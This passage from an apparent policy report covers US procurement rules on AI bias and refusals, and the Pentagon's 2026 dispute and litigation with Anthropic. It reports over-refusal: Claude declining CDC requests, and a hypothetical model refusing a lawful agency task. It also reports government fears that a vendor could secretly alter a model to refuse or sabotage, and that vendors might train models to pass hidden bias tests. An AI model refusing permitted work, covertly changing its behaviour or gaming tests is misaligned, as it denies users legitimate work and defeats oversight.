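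Kendal's accusation is about access to Claude, not Claude's answers. A company that turns away a customer may be applying its usage policy, acting on an automated fraud check or objecting to the customer's politics. Determining which happened here would require knowing the reason Anthropic gave and how it treated similar groups on the left. The accusation remains unproven, and Anthropic does not appear to have answered the column publicly. In reply to a different complaint, a spokesperson told The Daily Signal for *AI Claims Political Neutrality* that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, but that statement doesn't address who may use Claude.

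### Who can censor a chatbot?

Kendal and Bailey both used "censorship" to describe a private company's choices. The First Amendment restrains the government, and companies have speech rights of their own. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, made this argument in a joint comment to the FTC. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to display. In their view, choosing how to train and instruct a model is similar, and users have a separate right to receive what the model writes.

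The comparison is reasonable for deliberate rules, such as an instruction to keep political opinions out of answers, but weaker for unintended behavior. OpenAI had dismissed ChatGPT's biases as bugs, and a company that has called a refusal a bug can't easily defend it later as an editorial judgement.

A company can also do harm by refusing, even when it has a legal right to refuse. If a few companies control tools that most people need for work, being shut out of them could matter more than losing a social media account. The three groups accept that concentration in the industry is a real concern, but they want the government to respond by enforcing competition law. This is a better remedy than policing answers, provided that competitors differ in what they refuse, because users gain little from a choice of chatbots that all turn them away.

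Official pressure raises a more serious constitutional problem when it becomes what lawyers call "jawboning", the use of threats to get from a private speaker what officials could not lawfully order. Jordan's inquiry rested on the idea that Biden's officials had done this to AI companies. By the same standard, Bailey should not have threatened companies over a ranking of presidents. In 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought a related claim of retaliation before a court.

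Not every official complaint is jawboning. Blackburn objected to a false statement of fact about a real person, which defamation law can punish, so Google's free-speech defence is weaker there than it would be against Bailey. Consumer-protection law also has legitimate uses against chatbots, and several states have invoked it in lawsuits over children's safety. Colorado's law governed decisions about loans and jobs, so xAI's speech argument is weaker than it would be against a law on what Grok may say about politics.

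That argument also makes the FTC's proposal harder to defend, because if a model is its developer's protected expression, the government will struggle to punish the developer for giving it an ideology. The Justice Department based its case on equal protection, which allowed it to side with xAI without endorsing that argument. The three groups also warned that a future FTC could use the same power against models' answers on climate science or vaccines.

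The FTC and these critics come closest to agreeing on disclosure. The critics object to forcing a company to condemn itself by declaring that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. They think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive in court, since the prompts already exist and a company would not have to take sides. Companies would then have to disclose instructions like the one telling Claude to avoid writing about real public figures, but published prompts would not have explained why ChatGPT refused to praise Trump in 2023 if that refusal came from training.

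## Federal purchasing rules against "woke AI", 2025–2026

The FTC's proposal would affect any company that offers an AI model to consumers. The government has more direct influence over companies it buys from, because it can write its demands into their contracts. President Trump used this power against "woke AI" on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

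### The executive order

The order cites three incidents without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the pope, America's founders and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The complaints about pictures match those about Gemini in February 2024, and the apocalypse question closely resembles one from 2023, when a reporter asked ChatGPT about using a slur to stop a bomb. Incidents of the kind that spread as viral screenshots had become the stated grounds for federal policy. As far as the order shows, none of the three came from government work, and only one was a refusal.

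Trump said the false pictures came from a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", which went beyond the evidence. Google had admitted only that it tuned Gemini for variety and failed to allow for exceptions.

The order allows agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two Unbiased AI Principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily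 see them.

That exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. An official who asks for a progressive critique of a policy may have one. A vendor may even sell a model with a built-in slant if it is open about it, which the order allows it to do by disclosing the model's system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Trump also asked for exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate", and for rules that account for technical limits and let vendors comply in different ways. If a vendor breaches its contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

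The rules followed from pictures such as Gemini's Vikings, which a separate image model drew, but the principles apply to purchases of models that produce "natural-language responses". The order could still cover such a case if a chatbot had rewritten the user's request for the image model, as Gemini probably did, because the chatbot is a language model.

The order does not require a model to answer every request. A model that wrote talking points for one party but declined to write them for the other would be hard to call neutral. A vendor worried about this could have its model decline both requests, as Amazon did with Alexa.

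### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and buy, had 120 days to write detailed guidance and took three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December. The memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI".

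An agency that wants to buy a language model must now ask the vendor for at least four things:

- its acceptable use policy, which is another name for a usage policy
- a summary of the model, its data or the wider system, typically covering training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, as well as the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gave the example of a test with paired prompts on political topics, the kind Anthropic had published a month earlier. He told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

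The big developers already publish usage policies and summaries of their models, so many could meet the minimum requirements without changing their chatbots' answers. The pressure comes from the risk of losing a contract later. Agencies must make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which lets them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report violations. New contracts had to include the principles immediately, and agencies were to add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending one. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless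 OMB's director decides otherwise.

Under this approach, an agency reads a vendor's refusal policy before it buys, and can choose another model if the filters block work the agency needs.

### One agency's version

The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions on 8 May 2026, about eight weeks after OMB's deadline. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), has the same title as Vought's memorandum and includes a ready-made contract clause that states the principles as duties.

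Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The vendor must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and give the department summary results on request. It must also verify every year that the model still complies, and give advance notice of changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the department finds a material breach, it notifies the vendor in writing and sets a deadline for the vendor to fix the fault at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract.

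The Department of Energy's definition of neutrality is broader than the one in Trump's order, which forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma. Read literally, the department's clause forbids any default answer that disadvantages a viewpoint, and almost any true statement does that. For example, telling a user that the Earth is warming disadvantages the view that it isn't. The clause also requires truth-seeking, which would presumably permit that answer, but it does not specify which duty takes precedence.

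The department also wants tests for "demographic" bias, and its instructions call for attention to civil rights. Two weeks earlier, the Justice Department had attacked Colorado's law for making companies prevent unintended differences between groups. The two positions can coexist, since a duty to test for such differences is weaker than a duty to prevent them. Still, the letter suggests that procurement officials read "bias" in both its ordinary technical sense and its political one.

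For now, the clause excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The department said that applying the policy to research was too complex and promised further guidance. Like the order, the clause does not directly limit refusals.

### The two drafts of GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other agencies buy, so its terms could apply much more widely than the Department of Energy's. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that did address refusals. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company supplying the model. GSA added that this did not require retraining a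 model or altering its weights. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. Two law firm analyses compare it with the earlier version: *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* from Jenner & Block (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* from Holland & Knight (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

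| Provision | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data, except in common products or incidental uses |
| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of the particular contract or order |
| Refusals | Forbidden if they rest on a vendor's discretionary policies; no retraining required | Bar removed, according to Pullin and colleagues; kept, according to Letson and colleagues |
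| Strength of the neutrality duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | The contractor must "ensure" compliance |
| Named dogma | Diversity, equity and inclusion | None |
| Forbidden conduct | Intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments | Intentionally introducing or embedding them, for example through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts |
| Government's own tests | No duty to reveal them | A duty to reveal them only when penalising a vendor for bias |
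| Cost of removing a model after a breach | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays, up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in |
| Changing the terms for one order | Agency and vendor could agree to revise the licence and some other terms | Needs the contracting officer's written authorisation |

The two firms disagree about whether the June text kept the bar on refusals, and Pullin and colleagues, who list it among the main deletions, are probably right. A third firm's summary, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), lists the rights that the June licence gives the government without the sentence about refusals, which was among them in March. Contractors' complaints also suggest that the bar was removed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) makes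 26 separate objections to the June text, some of them about single words, but never mentions a bar on refusals, which so thorough a group is unlikely to have overlooked.

GSA had also allowed more bargaining in March than the words "must not refuse" suggest. The agency and the vendor could agree to change the paragraph containing that ban for an individual order, so a vendor with enough leverage might have kept its refusals. They could not change the paragraph that required neutrality.

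Trump's order and Energy's clause both explicitly exempted judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. This exemption was the order's main concession, but the March text omits it, and so does the June wording that the Coalition quotes. A reader could still argue that a model writing a partisan essay on request isn't "manipulating" anything.

### When a model declines an agency's request

Suppose a benefits agency asks a chatbot to search 500 claimants' public posts for signs that they live beyond their declared income. The request is lawful, but the vendor's usage policy forbids profiling individuals, and the model declines. Whether the refusal is a breach depends on the draft and on what caused the model to refuse.

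| Why the model declined | March draft | June draft, without the bar |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or system prompt applies the vendor's policy | Breach | Probably no breach, unless the order specifically includes this work |
| The model learned the policy in training | Unclear | Same as above |
| The model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one | Probably no breach, since no policy called for the refusal | Probably no breach |
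| The work would be illegal | No breach | No breach |

The unclear case would have caused the most trouble. GSA's March draft forbade the refusal but exempted the vendor from making the one change that would reliably remove it. The exemption was narrower than it looked, because GSA could still have demanded a new line in the system prompt, such as one stating that the agency has authority for this work. A contracting officer would also have struggled to tell which cause had produced a particular refusal.

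The order's specific terms matter in June because the clause still took precedence over conflicting vendor policies. An agency that wrote the search for claimants into its order could argue that the clause overrode the vendor's usage policy. The vendor would reply that the licence covers only "commercially available features" and that it doesn't sell that feature to anyone. If Letson and colleagues are right and the bar survived, the June results would match those for March.

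Neutrality is a separate test. A chatbot that refused to search anyone's posts would pass, but if it agreed to search posts by Republicans and not by Democrats, the agency could allege a breach under both drafts. Under the March draft, the vendor could have argued that it had made commercial efforts to prevent this. The June draft removed that defence, though the agency might still have to show that someone had introduced the difference intentionally.

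### Why GSA reversed itself

Neither Trump's order nor Vought's memorandum bars refusals, which suggests that GSA took the idea from elsewhere. The most likely source is the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" clause in its contract with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the March draft in the context of that dispute, after which the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also covered the draft and the dispute together and described the attack on "woke AI" as a further aim of the draft. But the timing is inconclusive, since Letson and colleagues trace GSA's first version to January and the bar could therefore be older than the order to stop using Anthropic.

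If that is right, the March draft combined two different complaints about chatbots. Critics of "woke AI" object that a model slants its answers, while the Pentagon objected that a vendor limited what the military could do with a model.

GSA attributed the June revisions to comments on the earlier text, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes "substantial pushback from industry". The changes support this explanation. Pullin and colleagues report that industry objected mainly to the March draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components, its unlimited licence and the informal way GSA was making the rule. GSA made concessions on all four but tightened the neutrality duty, which was not among these main objections.

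Commercial objections therefore explain the removal of the bar on refusals better than a change of view about "woke AI" does. Another possible influence is what Parker Poe (2026) calls "other developments on the use of LLMs across government", which could include Anthropic's lawsuit.

Dropping the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had a limited effect, because OMB had already dropped it in December and Trump's order, which still mentions DEI, remained in force.

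### The clause that took effect

Comments on the June draft closed on 3 August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, and that the contested provisions this time included the neutrality duty in the Unbiased AI Principles. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the entire rule.

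At the end of September, GSA issued a third version of the clause through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing regulations without first completing a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its large schedule contracts, through which many agencies buy commercial products. A formal rulemaking is still to follow.

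Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the policy dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This is close to what the Coalition had requested. It had argued that an absolute duty would punish vendors for a limit of the technology, because all language models sometimes invent facts and none can guarantee truthful answers. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also reported that the text included changes sought by industry groups.

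Other parts of the final clause give the government more freedom. Under the June version, it could suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, but now it can suspend one "at any time". If its chatbot kept refusing requests, the agency in the benefits example could stop using the model without proving a breach. It could charge the vendor for removing the model only after ending the contract for cause, and the charge could not exceed 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. There is no mention of a bar on refusals in Will's account of the changes.

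Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias or "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The March draft included a version of this duty alongside its ban on refusals based on vendors' policies, so GSA evidently did not regard every restriction on a model as a defect even then.

The principles remain in force even though GSA left them out. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to their removal but pointed out that Trump's order still binds agencies. GSA can still ask contractors how they test for compliance with the principles. An agency that buys through GSA may also have to add its own neutrality terms, as the Energy Department has done.

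### Arguments over neutrality as a contract term

The Coalition called terms such as "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable, and asked GSA to replace them with objective criteria or an established test. Vague contract terms are a problem because one contracting officer may accept a model that another rejects. The Coalition's members also objected that many of them resell or adapt other companies' models, and could be liable for a slant that the developer had trained in and they could not remove.

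Some vagueness is unavoidable because nobody has produced a definition of political neutrality that all sides accept. The final clause is less vague but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content "ideological" and refuse to deal with a vendor over it.

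The secrecy of the government's tests makes this worse. Under the March draft, GSA could test a deployed model at any time without showing the vendor its questions or methods. Hiding the questions is reasonable, because a vendor that knew them could train its model to pass. But if the method is hidden too, the vendor can't tell a real fault from a bad test. The June draft would have made GSA reveal its benchmarks when it used them to penalise a vendor for bias, which is fairer, but the disclosure would come late. GSA could have published its method and a few sample questions from the start and kept the other questions secret.

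Critics also fear that officials will use a neutrality rule to push models to the right. The order gives them some grounds, because the one dogma it names is associated with the left, and it counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. A model cannot fairly summarise American debates about policing without mentioning systemic racism. A vendor unsure what the secret tests contain might train its model to avoid the subject, which would make the model less accurate and less balanced. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the final wording leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, but he thought it gave far less opportunity for political abuse than the earlier drafts.

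A shift to the right would not by itself prove these critics correct. If most leading models' default answers please liberals more than conservatives, as Stray and colleagues found, making those models more neutral would move them to the right. It would be an abuse to push them past the middle or to treat well-supported facts as ideology, but outsiders could detect either abuse only if they could see the tests.

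The administration's case rests on the government's position as a buyer. In the order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market but has an obligation "not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". This is a strong argument, though a limited one. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to reject one that gives unprompted political opinions, and a future Democratic administration would want the same protection from a model that leaned right. The order and Vought's memorandum are also more restrained than their critics sometimes acknowledge, since they rely largely on disclosure and give vendors a chance to correct faults.

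The case for needing a special rule is weaker. The order gives no example of a biased model harming an agency's work, and political slant hardly arises in many official tasks. Vought himself observed that truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Buying is also harder to separate from regulating than Trump suggested. Developers usually train one model for all their customers, so a change made to satisfy the government could alter the answers everyone gets. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to ask their suppliers about content moderation and safety guardrails before the June draft became final. Such questions are one way a federal contract can put pressure on a developer's refusal policy.

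### Contracts refused or ended

Enforcement has had little time to develop. OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to revise their policies, the Energy Department's clause arrived in May, and GSA's became mandatory in October. A vendor would normally get notice and a chance to correct its model before losing a contract.

The best-known exclusion of an AI company from federal work in this period was Anthropic's. Burr & Forman attribute it to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, not to a finding that Claude had breached the Unbiased AI Principles. The reports on the final clause by Pullin and colleagues and by Will name no vendor that lost business for breaching the principles. The absence of a named vendor is weak evidence about how agencies are using the rules, because an agency can pass over a model during bidding without alleging bias, and a vendor that adjusts its model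 to keep a contract has no reason to announce it.

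## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

The White House's purchasing rules against "woke AI" do not apply to national security systems, but the Pentagon adopted its own policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it out on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He complained about progressive bias in AI models and, separately, about the limits that AI companies place on military use. Seven weeks later, President Trump called Anthropic "woke" in a dispute that concerned only those limits.

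### Two complaints in one paragraph

Under a heading that dismissed "Utopian Idealism", Hegseth wrote that DEI had no place in the department, which must therefore avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. In the next sentence, he wrote that the department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the government use a model for anything legal, regardless of the vendor's usage policy.

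A model can have a strict usage policy or none at all, whether or not it is politically slanted. Complaints about slant and complaints about usage limits share the idea that a technology company is imposing its values on the military. That is a fair description of some usage limits, but those limits aren't necessarily progressive.

The demand for objectivity is also harder to apply than the demand for a contract clause. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treated "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, along with DEI, as "blockers". Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

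### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic was an established military supplier by 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it reached an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

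Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every remaining limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon therefore made this demand months before Hegseth's memorandum put usage limits and DEI in the same paragraph.

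Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also wrote that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

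Besides its technical reasons, the company said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A more reliable model would remove the worry about autonomous weapons, but not the worry about surveillance, which stems from outdated law. The Pentagon could fairly reply that updating the law is a job for Congress, not a supplier.

### Contract terms and the CDC's refusals

Both limits were purely contractual, so neither made Claude refuse anything. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to sift through millions of Americans' messages, the usage policy would not have blocked the answer. Anthropic could have complained of a breach only if it had found out.

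By contrast, the model itself did refuse requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, because the agency was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. The ruling does not describe the prompts, but a public health agency has good reason to ask questions about diseases that would look suspicious from a stranger. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. During the negotiations with Michael, it reported that the issue was "now almost resolved".

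The government's lawyers later cited the CDC episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although it involved a different version of Claude and a different kind of limit. The comparison does not help their case, because Claude's refusal of officials' requests led to a fix, while the ban on Anthropic followed a disagreement over two contract terms that could not have blocked any request.

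### The ultimatum and the posts

Both sides argued in public, though their private negotiations stayed polite. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production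 Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would never let "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then accused Anthropic on X of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

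Trump complained that Anthropic wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Neither he nor Hegseth mentioned DEI, a slanted answer or a refusal by Claude. Trump's July 2025 order had used "woke" for models that sacrifice accuracy to diversity, but he now applied the word to a company that wanted a say in how the military used a model Hegseth had just praised. Hegseth's memorandum had made this shift easy by presenting ideological tuning and usage limits as parts of one problem.

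The label is a poor guide to who took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, but also from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, former service secretaries and a group of Catholic theologians. The only outside brief it lists for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

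### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law" and that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He warned that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

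His concern about approval had some basis. Michael later explained that Anthropic had been willing to make exceptions to its limits, but only if the department called the company in real time. A commander under attack could hardly accept that. But the obvious answer was to reject the term or buy from another company. Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. He turned out to be referring to a comment an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor, and Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

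Anthropic refuted the warning about sabotage with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". In that case, Anthropic's contract limits would have become hidden refusals that officers might discover only in battle.

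The worry about sabotage has some basis, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that planned sabotage could also sign an "any lawful use" clause and go ahead anyway, so it is hard to see why Hegseth would have withdrawn his threat in return for a signature. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

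### The rulings in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. By then the Justice Department had retreated from the ban's original wording. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

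On 27 August, Lin issued a final ruling in Anthropic's favor on most of its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been publicly debating how far the government should use AI.

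Much of the evidence of motive came from what the officials said. Lin quoted "woke", "Leftwing nut jobs", "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and concluded that Trump and Hegseth wanted to make an example of a critic. The government relied on an earlier case where an appeals court had found that some hostile remarks were not enough to prove retaliation. Lin pointed out that those remarks appeared in talking points accompanying an executive order, whereas here the hostile language was in the orders themselves. Michael had also listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown.

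Lin used the label "woke" only as evidence of why officials acted, and the ruling does not make it unlawful to call a company that. Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that officials had discriminated against its viewpoint.

Lin's account of the motive is open to question. She read Trump's accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure, but his next words were about forcing the military to obey terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. The timing also supports her account less than it first appears to. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties a day after Amodei publicly refused, but Hegseth had threatened similar ones two days before the refusal. Amodei's essay and interview came even earlier, and Lin noted that nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Most plausibly,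 Anthropic's refusal to sign led to the threat, and its public criticism made officials more eager to punish it publicly.

Commentators on the right disagreed about the result. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

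Lin also found that the designation went beyond the law it relied on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. She found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. The ruling does not stop the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic, choosing another supplier, or demanding an "any lawful use" clause from every supplier.

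### The separate case in Washington

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which reached the opposite result.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: penalties suspended | 8 April: request to suspend the designation denied |
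| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| What prompted the designation | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of contract terms |

In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during the war with Iran. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in that war. In the text of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traces the designation to a refusal by Anthropic.

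At the hearing in May, two of the three judges took the worry about opaque models more seriously than Lin later did. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted.

Katsas and Rao held in September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion. The court attributed the designation to Anthropic's rejection of contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's law blog post *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's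 definition of a supply chain risk.

The two main rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws. Government lawyers made this point before the September decision, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary" in Section 3252, whereas the Pentagon can use the 2018 law without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Anthropic's account of the Washington ruling. But the rulings conflict on retaliation, because the same constitutional protection applies in both courts.

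Under the September ruling, many other AI companies could qualify as supply chain risks if an unpredictable model and a dispute over contract terms are enough to create one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticised the decision for widening the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand.

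On 13 October Anthropic asked the same judges or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Washington designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling concerns the wider ban.

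### What other AI companies agreed to

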